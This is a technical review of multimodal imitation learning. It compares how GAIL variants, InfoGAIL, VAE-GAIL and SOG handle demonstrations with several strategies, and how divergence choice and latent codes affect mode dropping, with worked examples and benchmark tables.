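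In their main bandit test, Ke and colleagues set ε to 0.28, just above the value at which JS switches from A to M, and reported that JS selects M. At ε = 0.24, it would have selected A. They also plotted the divergences for a range of ε and described JS as lying between the other two, which is a better summary than their general statement that JS covers modes.

In the last row of the table, M is a fair coin flip between a and b, and every f-divergence is 0. This includes reverse KL, which therefore does not favour fewer strategies as such. Instead, it penalises behaviour that is rare among the experts. If the expert picked c once in a thousand times, reverse KL would be lower for M than for A as long as M picked c less than about one time in six.

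### The evidence for calling JS mode-seeking

Wang and colleagues support their claim by citing *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), in which Theis, van den Oord and Bethge fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. When they minimised the JS divergence, the Gaussian fitted one peak well and ignored the rest of the data. With forward KL, it spread over the data and put a lot of probability between the peaks.

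The same thing can happen in the driving example, where the experts steer at −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the policy is a Gaussian of the same width. The policy's JS divergence from the experts is 0.216 when it is centred on one side and at least 0.55 when it is centred on 0, where it steers at the obstacle. A policy that minimised the JS divergence exactly would therefore steer to one side. Forward KL is lowest at 0, because the centre that maximises the likelihood of the data for a Gaussian of fixed width is their average. This is why Ke and colleagues' cloned racing driver hits the obstacle.

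Theis and colleagues note that most of the usual training objectives give the same answer if the model can represent the data exactly and there are enough data. They also minimised the JS divergence directly, using the known density of the data, and they warn that what GANs optimise in practice can be very different. Their example therefore shows what JS favours for one kind of restricted model, but not what GAIL does. Wang and colleagues also describe policy gradients as mode-seeking, which fits the earlier explanation of mode dropping better, since the policy learns only from the actions it tries.

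### Ke and colleagues' experiments

The second test uses a three-by-three grid whose centre is undesirable. The expert has two routes around it, and both the actions and the movements are noisy. For each divergence, Ke and colleagues calculated the exact value between the expert and every policy in a fixed set, then picked the policy with the lowest. Under reverse KL, this policy goes right, along one of the expert's routes. Under forward KL and JS, it goes up, between the two routes.

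Ke and colleagues then trained policies by policy gradient, using a discriminator to estimate each divergence from samples. Reverse KL again led to a single strategy in both the bandit and the grid, while forward KL and JS did not. They take this as evidence that forward KL and JS are unsafe when demonstrations have several modes.

However, the grid policies in this test could hardly have behaved differently. Each has one adjustable angle per cell, and the directions nearest that angle are the most likely. To give left and right equal probability, the angle has to point up or down. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the policy then goes left 7% of the time, right 7%, and in the direction between them 85%. A policy with a separate score for each direction could have split its choices evenly between left and right. The result shows how JS behaves with a policy that has to average to cover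 both sides.

Ke and colleagues also compared sample-based estimates with the true divergences. The estimates for forward KL and JS were often much too low for the policies that scored best under those divergences. One reason is that samples from a policy never include expert actions the policy has dropped, so an estimate based on those samples cannot detect an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL may also take an enormous number of samples to estimate well, because its ideal discriminator outputs −q/p, which can grow without limit where experts rarely go.

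The larger tests, on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, could not show whether either method preserves multiple modes, because Ke and colleagues had to generate the demonstrations with a reinforcement-learning policy and describe them as "single modal". Reverse KL earned more reward than GAIL on three robots and about the same on three others. Both methods tended to get stuck until the researchers mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 20%.

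### Is one strategy enough?

Ke and colleagues justify reverse KL by arguing that many tasks require only one of the experts' strategies, and that learning all of them, as InfoGAIL tries to do, would be very slow when there are many. A car that always passes an obstacle on the left gets to its destination, and its behaviour is predictable because an expert has driven that way. If a policy cannot represent passing on both sides, losing one of them is a much less serious failure than hitting the obstacle.

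The argument works when the goal is to complete a task, but not when the goal is to learn the variety itself. An engineer who tests a self-driving car against simulated traffic needs some drivers who pass on the left and some who pass on the right, in realistic proportions. A car tested only against drivers who pass on the left could be unprepared for the others. A system meant to learn each person's preferences fails if it collapses to one mode, because it gives everyone the same strategy.

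Reverse KL also tends to favour the majority. If 90% of experts pass on the left, always going left has a reverse KL of 0.105, and always going right has one of 2.303. Training may still end on the right if it starts there, but the policy that ignores the minority has the lower, better score. If the goal is to simulate a population or serve individuals, this is ordinary mode dropping, even if every run is safe.

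### How the reward formula changes the divergence

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that a small change in the reward can change which divergence is minimised. They started from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that is also meant to recover the expert's reward function. AIRL trains a similar discriminator but rewards each pair with log u, where u is the discriminator's estimate of the ratio p/q. They showed that this minimises reverse KL.

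For any f-divergence, raising the policy's probability q of a pair changes the divergence at the rate f(u) − u·f′(u), so a reward of u·f′(u) − f(u) pushes the policy in the direction that reduces the divergence fastest. Apart from constants, this reward is log u for reverse KL, log(1 + u) for JS and u for forward KL. The JS reward is the same as Ho and Ermon's −log D, because D = 1/(1 + u).

The next table applies these rewards to the earlier example, in which the experts pass a single obstacle on the left and right equally often. It shows the average push towards going right when the policy goes right with probability p and the discriminator is optimal.

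| Reward | Divergence | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log u | Reverse KL | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| log(1 + u) | JS | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| u | Forward KL | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.499 |

All three rewards push this policy towards the even split, because the policy can represent both sides. Reverse KL pushes slightly harder than JS, despite its reputation for dropping modes. Only forward KL's push does not fade as passes on the right become rare. But when such a pass happens once in a thousand runs, the push comes from a reward of 500 for that one run. Most batches contain no such run, so most updates don't benefit from it.

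Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed −u log u, rather than u, as the reward for forward KL and called the method FAIRL. Averaged over the policy's behaviour, this reward is exactly minus the forward KL, but that does not make it the right reward for a policy update, which treats rewards as fixed. In the example above, FAIRL's push is −0.75 at p = 10% and −1.94 at p = 1%, so it drives the policy further from the side it has nearly lost. Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that the reward is strongly negative for pairs the expert visits more than the policy does, and they interpret this as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. With two separate strategies and an ideal discriminator, FAIRL would instead drop one of them.

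The same distinction affects GAIL. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse the reward log(1 − D), in Ho and Ermon's notation, and Hausman and colleagues used the same form. With rewards held fixed during each update, this form minimises reverse KL minus twice the JS divergence, rather than JS itself. Its push towards a side with p = 1% is only 0.011, about a third of the push from −log D. Two programs called GAIL can therefore differ in how strongly they push the policy back towards a rare strategy.

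Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations of a walking "ant", cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. They concluded that adversarial methods beat cloning because they match the states the expert visits, and that the direction of the KL divergence was not the main reason. They had also suspected that mode-seeking might be an advantage, but their results neither supported this nor ruled it out. They wrote that testing it would need experts with several modes.

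In another experiment, which is more informative about covering modes, they trained policies without demonstrations, using a reverse-KL reward to match a chosen distribution of states. In a simple task with a moving point, the policies matched complex targets with several modes, so reverse KL did not prevent a flexible policy from covering them.

### Learning the divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, proposed to learn the divergence along with the policy. Their method relies on the same way of estimating f-divergences from samples as Ke and colleagues' does:

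D_f = max over T:  E_expert[T(s,a)] − E_policy[f\*(T(s,a))]

Here T is a discriminator with unrestricted output, and f\*(t) is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u. In f-GAIL, a second network represents f\*. The network's structure keeps f\* convex, and the program shifts f\* after each update to keep f(1) at 0. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the estimated divergence and the policy to minimize it. Zhang and colleagues reason that the policy can learn the most from the divergence that gives the largest difference.

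This principle doesn't determine which modes to keep. In the bandit, A has an infinite forward KL and M an infinite reverse KL, so the largest divergence is infinite for both and gives no reason to choose one over the other. More basically, there is no largest divergence unless the policy is perfect, because doubling f doubles the divergence without breaking either condition. In practice, network size and training length must limit how large the divergence gets.

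Zhang and colleagues tested f-GAIL on six control tasks, where it earned more reward than GAIL, AIRL, behavioral cloning and Ke and colleagues' reverse-KL method. On the four harder tasks, it reached at least 80% of the expert's performance with every amount of data tested. The demonstrations for each task came from a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. The researchers did not measure how many strategies the learner kept, so its higher reward could come from better control alone.

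### Tests on data with several modes

In *Expected Information Maximization*, Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020) tested both directions of KL on data with several modes. Their models were mixtures of Gaussians that produce a whole trajectory at once, so no policy interacted with a simulator during training. They compared a new method for minimising reverse KL with the usual way of fitting mixtures, which maximises likelihood and so minimises forward KL.

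In one task, a path had to go over or under each of three obstacles, which gives eight modes. About 13% of the paths in the data hit an obstacle. The reverse-KL model found most of the modes and did not average between them. The forward-KL model did poorly even with eight Gaussians, enough for one per mode, because training did not assign them well. The model missed some modes, and some of its Gaussians averaged over several others.

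A second task asked a robot arm with ten joints to reach any point on a line. With few Gaussians, the reverse-KL model reached only parts of the line. It covered more of the line as the researchers added Gaussians, as one would expect if reverse KL drops modes mainly because the model has too few Gaussians to cover them. The forward-KL model averaged between arm positions and missed the line even with many Gaussians.

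Becker and colleagues also compared their method with the f-GAN approach on data from random mixtures. Both methods tried to minimise reverse KL, but theirs came much closer to the minimum, especially in higher dimensions. Because the divergence was the same, the difference came from their training procedure, which avoids an adversarial game and limits how far each update can move the model. None of these tests included JS or GAIL, so they cannot settle the original disagreement directly.

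*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to human demonstrations, again without a simulator during training. A single policy gives more weight to the recorded actions to which it already assigns high probability, and so ignores strategies it cannot represent. To recover those strategies, the method trains several such policies together. One term in the objective discourages two policies from giving high weight to the same data, and another rewards the group for covering all of it. Each policy can then specialise in one strategy while the others cover the rest, which is how latent codes are supposed to divide strategies in GAIL.

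## The 2022 comparison in which InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL both failed

Testing whether a method recovers the demonstrators' strategies requires demonstrations with known strategies and a score that falls when the policy loses one. Vahabpour and colleagues built such a test in 2022 and ran InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL on nine tasks. Both methods fell far short of the experts on most tasks, while the researchers' own method, a form of behaviour cloning, nearly matched the experts on most.

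The comparison is good evidence that the two older methods are hard to get working. It is weaker evidence about mode collapse, because some of the worst scores seem to come from robots that could barely run in any direction.

### The tasks and the score

The simplest task, taken from Li and colleagues' paper, has three roughly circular paths. Six more tasks use simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" runs forwards and backwards in one task and in six directions 60 degrees apart in another. A two-legged "cheetah" runs forwards and backwards, a humanoid moves in six directions, and a walker and a one-legged hopper each move at six different speeds. The last two tasks vary continuously. In one, the cheetah runs at any speed between 1.5 and 3, and in the other, FetchReach, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for any point in a cube.

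In the first seven tasks, each strategy has its own reward function. On the circles task, for example, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each of the 1,000 steps in a run, depending on how close it is to the right circle. The researchers paired the codes with the strategies in whichever way gave the highest total reward. They trained each method with four random seeds, picked the training iteration with the best score, and reported the average over 100 runs.

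A policy gets the maximum score only if it produces every strategy and uses a different code for each. The table shows what an ant would score in the six-direction task if it always ran at the same speed and its reward equaled its speed in the required direction.

| What the ant does with its six codes | Share of the full score |
|---|---|
| Runs in a different direction under each | 100% |
| Loses one direction and runs in a neighbouring one under two codes | 92% |
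| Loses one direction and runs in the opposite one under two codes | 75% |
| Runs in the same direction under every code | 0% |
| Picks a direction at random in each run, whatever the code | 0% |

These figures use the most favourable pairing of codes and directions. For the ant that runs in the opposite direction under two codes, matching five codes exactly would give only 67%, because the ant would run the wrong way under the sixth and score −1. A better pairing gives 75%, with three codes matched exactly and the other three 60 degrees off, scoring 0.5 each.

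A policy can therefore lose a strategy and still score quite well. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, since the ant in the last row has kept all six directions but doesn't use the code to choose between them. (The table assumes that each strategy is paired with a different code. The paper doesn't state this outright, but otherwise an ant that ran forwards under every code could get full marks.)

### What the two methods scored

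The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Task | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 3 paths | 766 ± 68 | 912 ± 9 | 998 ± 0.1 |
| Ant, 2 directions | 221 ± 296 | −385 ± 67 | 1,069 ± 110 |
| Ant, 6 directions | −15 ± 88 | −573 ± 63 | 1,032 ± 254 |
| Cheetah, 2 directions | 484 ± 919 | 84 ± 152 | 1,686 ± 135 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 1,334 ± 461 | 2,286 ± 946 | 6,207 ± 293 |
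| Walker, 6 speeds | 947 ± 105 | 1,184 ± 68 | 1,965 ± 395 |
| Hopper, 6 speeds | 1,217 ± 71 | 1,066 ± 30 | 2,230 ± 439 |

VAE-GAIL scored higher than InfoGAIL on the circles, the humanoid and the walker, and InfoGAIL scored higher on the other four tasks.

The standard deviations help show what went wrong. Vahabpour (2022), in *Self-Organizing Generative Models for Diverse Imitation Learning*, explains that most of the reward in these tasks comes from moving in the right direction, and that moving in the wrong direction can make the reward negative. If an ant ran well in one of two directions but never in the other, it would earn about 1,000 in half of its runs and about −1,000 in the rest, for an average near 0 and a standard deviation near 1,000. With six directions, an ant that always ran the same way would have a standard deviation of about 700.

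VAE-GAIL's standard deviations on the ant tasks are 67 and 63, and InfoGAIL's on the six-direction task is 88. These ants probably ran badly under every code, which is a failure of control and not mode dropping. The negative averages also suggest this, because the reward for direction can't average less than 0 with the most favourable pairing. Something else must be making the averages negative, such as a penalty for effort.

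InfoGAIL's cheetah results look more like mode dropping. If half of the runs earned about 1,400 and half about −435, the average and standard deviation would match the table. That would mean the cheetah ran well in one direction and failed in the other.

For the continuous tasks, the researchers used other measures. SOG-BC and SOG-GAIL are their own methods.

| Measure | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | Expert |
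|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: mutual information between code and speed | 0.145 | 0.750 | 1.584 | 1.431 | – |
| FetchReach: targets hit | – | 18.6% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| FetchReach: entropy of the points reached, in nats | 0.27 | 0.85 | 2.05 | 1.89 | 2.18 |

Mutual information has no fixed maximum here because speed is continuous, but each figure can be converted to the correlation that would give the same information if both quantities were normally distributed. In nats, 0.145 corresponds to a correlation of 0.50, 0.750 to 0.88 and 1.584 to 0.98. VAE-GAIL's figure isn't strictly comparable, because it relates the cheetah's speed to the speed in the encoded demonstration and not to the code itself. It still shows that VAE-GAIL controlled speed fairly well, as Wang and colleagues had found with their walker.

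The FetchReach result is harder to reconcile with theirs. In their arm experiment, even the cloned policy could reach roughly the same place as the encoded demonstration, whereas in 2022 VAE-GAIL hit fewer than one target in five. InfoGAIL has no hit rate because it has no encoder to turn a demonstration into a code. InfoGAIL's entropy equals that of an arm whose reaches are spread evenly over about 15% of the volume the expert covered. The equivalent volume is about 26% for VAE-GAIL and 88% for SOG-BC.

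### Cloning with a search for the code

SOG stands for "self-organizing generative model". Like VAE-GAIL, it gets its codes from whole demonstrations, but it finds them by trial and error instead of training an encoder. SOG-BC, the cloning version, repeats the following steps:

1. Take some demonstrations and draw a set of candidate codes for each. If the codes are discrete, try all of them.
2. Run the policy network on the demonstration's states with each candidate, and measure the average squared error between its actions and the expert's.
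3. Keep the code with the lowest error for the whole demonstration.
4. Take a gradient step on the policy to reduce its error with that code.

For example, suppose an untrained policy steers at −0.1 under code 0 and at +0.2 under code 1. A demonstration of a left pass, with steering at −1, has a squared error of 0.81 under code 0 and 1.44 under code 1, so it gets code 0. For a right pass at +1, the errors are 1.21 and 0.64, so it gets code 1. The update then moves the steering under code 0 towards −1 and under code 1 towards +1. This enlarges a small accidental difference between the codes, much as can happen in InfoGAIL, but here the experts' actions determine the steering that each code ends up with.

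Vahabpour and colleagues show that SOG is closely related to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables. EM estimates how probable each code is for each demonstration, then updates the model using all the codes, weighted by their probabilities. *Hard* EM gives all the weight to the most probable code. The clustering method k-means works this way, and so does SOG if all codes are equally likely.

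SOG also approaches ordinary EM if the model assumes very little noise in the expert's actions. In the example, a single left-pass action gives code 0 a probability of only 58% if the assumed standard deviation is 1, but 99.4% if it is 0.25. A demonstration usually contains many actions, and their errors add up, so after 100 actions like this one, code 0 is almost certain even with a standard deviation of 1.

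The researchers point out that training must converge because choosing the best code and updating the policy both reduce the same loss, but it may still converge on the wrong codes. K-means also reduces its loss at every step, yet it can merge two groups and split a third. The researchers list capturing all modes "successfully without mode collapse" among their contributions, but in the caption to their plots of the walker's and hopper's speeds, they write that SOG recovered "most of the modes". SOG also had the same help that InfoGAIL had in earlier tests, since the number of discrete codes matched the true number of strategies.

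With continuous codes, the search covers only a random sample, and the sample size needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The FetchReach code has three dimensions, so the researchers searched one part of it at a time.

### What the discriminator adds

SOG-GAIL combines this form of cloning with GAIL. In each round, the policy runs in the simulator with a randomly drawn code, and the discriminator compares its state-action pairs with the experts'. The policy then takes a step to reduce the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus SOG's cloning loss, weighted by λ_S. The reinforcement-learning loss comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update much as TRPO does.

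The discriminator doesn't receive the code, and there is no mutual-information term, so only the cloning loss ties the codes to the experts' strategies. Because this loss applies throughout training, it can still correct a strategy that the policy has stopped using in the simulator. The next table shows the results for λ_S = 1.

| Task | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 3 paths | 992 | 986 | 998 |
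| Ant, 2 directions | 1,165 | 1,101 | 1,069 |
| Ant, 6 directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | 1,032 |
| Cheetah, 2 directions | 222 | 1,533 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 6,207 |
| Walker, 6 speeds | 1,915 | 1,699 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, 6 speeds | 2,222 | 2,015 | 2,230 |

On six of the seven tasks, adding the discriminator lowered the score, by up to 11%. The exception was the two-direction cheetah task, where cloning alone did worse than InfoGAIL. Cloning's standard deviation there was 957, so some runs must have gone much better than others. The researchers think the task is difficult and that SOG-GAIL's exploration in the simulator helped.

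Two further tests put the robots in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. In one, the researchers changed the ant's code during a run, so that it had to turn from one of its six directions to another. With SOG-BC the ant often fell over on sharp turns, while with SOG-GAIL it could switch between all six directions. In the other, they replaced 20% of the actions with random ones. A larger λ_S then worsened performance on several tasks, although without the random actions it had improved the score on every task except the two-direction cheetah.

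These results suggest that cloning separates the strategies and that adversarial training makes the policy more robust. VAE-GAIL is designed to use them for the same purposes, so it is not clear why it did so much worse. SOG-GAIL's search for codes could be more reliable than VAE-GAIL's encoder, or the more important difference could be that SOG-GAIL keeps its cloning loss during adversarial training. Testing VAE-GAIL with a cloning loss that also continues through adversarial training would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

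### Was it a fair test of the baselines?

Vahabpour and colleagues ran both baselines themselves, with some care. All the methods used the same policy network, and all the adversarial ones started from a cloned policy. For InfoGAIL, they tried seven weights on the mutual-information term, from 0.01 to 1. They reported the best iteration for each method, which helps every method, but a real user couldn't choose it this way without knowing the true reward.

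The starting policies were less equal. SOG-GAIL started from a policy cloned with the codes its search had found. InfoGAIL has no way to assign codes to demonstrations before training, so the researchers cloned its policy with random ones. In the steering example, random codes make left and right passes equally common under both codes. The policy then learns to ignore its code and steer at 0, the average of the experts' actions, because that minimizes squared error.

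This could be a very poor start for a robot that has to choose between running forwards and backwards from a standstill. Adversarial training would then have to make the codes differ and teach the robot to run at the same time. Starting from random weights, or cloning with codes from a simple clustering of the demonstrations, might have worked better. But the poor start may be a weakness of InfoGAIL as much as of the test, because Li and colleagues also started from a cloned policy and had no labels.

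VAE-GAIL may have done poorly for a different reason, because its encoder may have left the strategy out of the code. This can happen when the weight on the KL term is too high. In one test in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, raising that weight from 0.01 to 0.1 made the codes for four strategies overlap. The 2022 paper doesn't give the weight it used or show whether VAE-GAIL's codes separated the strategies. It describes a search over InfoGAIL's settings but no similar search for VAE-GAIL.

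The baselines may also have lacked parts of the original methods. The 2022 paper describes InfoGAIL as GAIL with a mutual-information term and doesn't mention the Wasserstein loss or the store of earlier runs. For VAE-GAIL, it doesn't mention the decoder that predicts states or the fixed cloned policy with a learned correction on top. InfoGAIL failed to separate the paths on the circles, the only task that the 2022 paper shares with Li and colleagues' InfoGAIL paper. Li and colleagues had found that it did separate them, but they gave no score, so it is hard to tell how large the disagreement is.

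The most useful missing test is whether the same code could learn to run well from a single expert. If it could, the failures with several experts would be much easier to interpret. GAIL can control these robots. In the benchmark of a software library, *imitation* (2022), it averaged 2,126 on an ant with one strategy, against 2,408 for the expert, and it almost matched the expert on a hopper and a walker. But AIRL, a related adversarial method, scored −110 on the same ant, although it nearly equalled the expert on a cheetah. An adversarial method can therefore fail badly on one robot even when there is only one strategy to learn.

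Cloning's strong results may also depend on the number of demonstrations, which the researchers don't report. They do say that cloning usually needs plenty of data.

### Evidence from other studies

An earlier result had suggested that InfoGAIL's codes could be unreliable. In a driving test, *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2017) compared the codes with the drivers' true classes, using a score that is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. InfoGAIL scored 0.16, while a VAE followed by k-means scored 0.24.

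Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *DPAIL*, tested GAIL and InfoGAIL on new sets of demonstrations. Their score is almost the opposite of the 2022 one. On the robot tasks, they calculated each run's reward under every strategy's reward function and kept the highest, so a policy with a single strategy could get full marks. They measured variety separately, by the entropy of the strategies closest to the runs. On the mazes, the score was the share of runs that reached any goal.

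| Task | GAIL: score | GAIL: entropy | InfoGAIL: score | InfoGAIL: entropy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2 directions | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Walker, 2 directions | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Medium maze, 3 goals | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| Large maze, 5 goals | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Ant, 4 directions | 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
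| Ant, 8 targets | 0.57 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 1.78 | 2.08 |

On the cheetah, the walker and the mazes, GAIL dropped almost every strategy but one. InfoGAIL kept more of them but usually performed worse, often carrying them out badly. This result is more favorable to InfoGAIL than the one from 2022, and it shows why a single number can mislead. The high entropies for the ant with four directions mean little because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a robot that moves almost at random also appears varied.

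InfoGAIL's results also depended on the random seed. The standard error of its entropy on the cheetah was 0.14 over five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.31. We would expect roughly that much variation if some runs kept both directions and others lost one.

Choi and colleagues also ran the control that the 2022 comparison lacked, training the ant on demonstrations with one, two, three and four directions. GAIL, InfoGAIL and the other methods all did better with one direction than with four, and most of the adversarial methods eventually failed to train as the number grew. So in this study, having several strategies in the data was part of the reason the ant didn't learn to run. The same may have been true in 2022, but the two InfoGAILs differed, because Choi and colleagues' version used a mixture of Gaussians for its policy.

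Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, again used the circles task, with InfoGAIL as one of the baselines. They report that their cloning method recovered the different policies better. This fits the 2022 ranking, but their method had the advantage of a style label for every demonstration. They used labels partly because they think learning the codes without them leads to "uncontrolled styles".

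A stronger mutual-information term doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, raised its weight in a simple maze where the experts all reached the same goal by slightly different routes. Many of the policy's paths bunched together, and others strayed from the demonstrations without any clear pattern. They found that Q had assigned many different codes to a small area near the start, so the policy could earn the extra reward there without taking different routes.

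They also tested a version of InfoGAIL whose discriminator receives the code, as VAE-GAIL's does, to see whether some code would reproduce speeds or positions missing from the demonstrations. Giving the discriminator the code reduced the error for a cheetah running at different speeds, but mostly increased it for a car changing lanes and a robot arm placing an object. Sreeramdass and colleagues suggest that the codes in those two tasks may have captured arbitrary differences, which the discriminator would then have enforced. Unlike VAE-GAIL, their version took the demonstrations' codes from Q rather than from an encoder trained to reconstruct the demonstrations. None of these later studies tested VAE-GAIL itself, so they neither confirm nor contradict its low scores from 2022.

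## Uneven demonstrations and the use of labels (2018 to 2023)

Suppose 90% of drivers take one route to a destination and 10% take another, and half the drivers on each route drive fast. Suppose also that InfoGAIL has two equally likely codes, as in Li and colleagues' driving tests. The table compares four policies it could learn. The last column shows the part of InfoGAIL's objective that differs between them, where I is the mutual information, λ is its weight, and lower values are better.

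| What the policy does with the code | Runs on the rare route | JS | I (nats) | 2·JS − λI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route per code | 50% | 0.102 | 0.693 | 0.203 − 0.693λ |
| Common route under both codes | 0% | 0.036 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Common route under code 0, rare route 20% of the time under code 1 | 10% | 0 | 0.075 | −0.075λ |
| Fast under code 0, slow under code 1, routes split 90/10 under both | 10% | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693λ |

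Most users would want each code to produce one route. But with two equally likely codes, half the runs follow a route that only a tenth of the drivers took, and the discriminator penalises this. A code that controls speed gives the same mutual information without the penalty. It scores better by 0.203 whatever the weight λ on mutual information, so changing λ cannot make the objective favour a code for the route.

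If everyone drove at the same speed, the best policy would depend on the weight λ. Assigning one route to each code would beat the third policy when λ is above about 0.33. At λ = 0.1, the best policy would be close to the third one, and its code would carry little information about the route. A user who knew the true proportions could repair the first policy after training by drawing the rare route's code a tenth of the time. No similar repair exists for a code that controls speed.

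Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem with motion recordings of real dogs in *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*. They wanted five codes, one each for walking, pacing, trotting, cantering and jumping, but found that InfoGAIL was prone to learning unwanted categories, such as a fast trot and a slow trot.

### Why more data would not help

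A representation is *disentangled* if each part of it controls one meaningful feature of the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone.

If two independent standard Gaussian numbers, z₁ and z₂, together determine a picture, a generator could produce exactly the same pictures from (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians. But changing one of the new numbers would change both of the old ones. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent continuous factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not identify the right one.

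The theorem doesn't strictly cover InfoGAIL's discrete codes, but the same problem arises with the drivers. With a suitable prior, either a code for route or a code for speed can reproduce the demonstrations exactly, so something besides the data, such as the network's design or a few labels, has to favour one of them.

The theorem also does not rule out success in practice, because a network may happen to favour the features people care about. Locatello and colleagues tested how often this happens by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They used six variants of the VAE, each with six settings and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels. These were image models, so the result is only suggestive for imitation. But someone who trains InfoGAIL ten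 times without knowing the strategies has the same difficulty choosing among the ten policies.

### Two scores for latent codes

*Elastic-InfoGAN* (Ojha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studied uneven data in image generation and used two scores that researchers later applied to imitation. Both scores are calculated from a table of how often each code produces each true category, according to a separately trained classifier.

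*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is the mutual information between codes and categories, divided by a measure of their entropies so that it runs from 0 to 1. A common version divides by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2·I(code; category) / (H(code) + H(category))

*Average entropy* (ENT) is the average entropy of the table's rows and columns. A row has low entropy if one code always produces the same category, and a column has low entropy if only one code produces that category. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

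Here are both scores for the four driving policies, calculated with equal numbers of runs for each code and an entropy of 0 for any route that no run takes.

| What the code does | NMI for routes | ENT for routes |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the route | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, always the common route | 0 | 0.173 |
| Slightly changes the chance of the rare route | 0.147 | 0.297 |
| Selects the speed | 0 | 0.509 |

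The first policy has perfect scores although it takes the rare route five times too often. The last policy reproduces the drivers' behaviour exactly but has the worst ENT, below even the policy that dropped the rare route. These scores measure whether the codes control the chosen categories, not whether the policy has kept the experts' variety.

NMI can also stay high after a strategy disappears. If a policy with three codes uses one of three strategies under two codes and another under the third code, its NMI is still 0.73, even though it never uses the remaining strategy. Neither score measures skill, since the classifier may assign a behaviour to a category even when the robot performs it badly.

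### Learning the proportions without labels

An obvious response to uneven data is to learn how often each code should occur. Ojha and colleagues did this with the *Gumbel-Softmax* distribution. To draw one of K codes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, a program can add random noise gᵢ, from what is called a Gumbel distribution, to each log pᵢ and pick the code with the highest total. Picking the highest blocks gradients, so Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with a smooth version:

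cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one code, but training can still adjust the probabilities.

This removes the penalty for giving each route its own code but doesn't make that the best solution. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the code, which is 0.325 nats for a 90/10 split. Giving each route its own code therefore scores −0.325λ, while a code that splits the demonstrations evenly by speed still scores −0.693λ.

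Ojha and colleagues therefore added a *contrastive loss*. It trains Q to give similar internal features to two altered copies of the same picture, such as a car and its mirror image, and different features to different pictures. The next table gives the NMI on uneven sets of handwritten digits, faces and cars.

| Method | Digits | Faces | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, equally likely codes | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.499 |
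| InfoGAN, true proportions | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.451 |
| Learned proportions | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.400 |
| Learned proportions and contrastive loss | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.850 |

Even using the true proportions made little difference. Without the contrastive loss, some codes grouped the cars by the direction they faced instead of by model. The loss helped because the researchers had chosen alterations that leave an object's identity unchanged, and this choice supplied information about which differences matter. Choosing alterations would be harder in driving, where a mirror image turns a left pass into a right pass.

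### Labels for every demonstration

If every demonstration has a label, the labels can define what the codes mean. In 2017, Merel and colleagues gave such labels to both the policy and the discriminator. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *ACGAIL*, added an auxiliary classifier instead. *Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that ACGAIL's discriminator predicts only whether a state-action pair comes from the demonstrations, while the classifier recovers the label. The two share parts of their networks, and both contribute to the policy's training. The classifier's role is similar to that of InfoGAIL's Q, but it learns the meaning of each code from labelled demonstrations.

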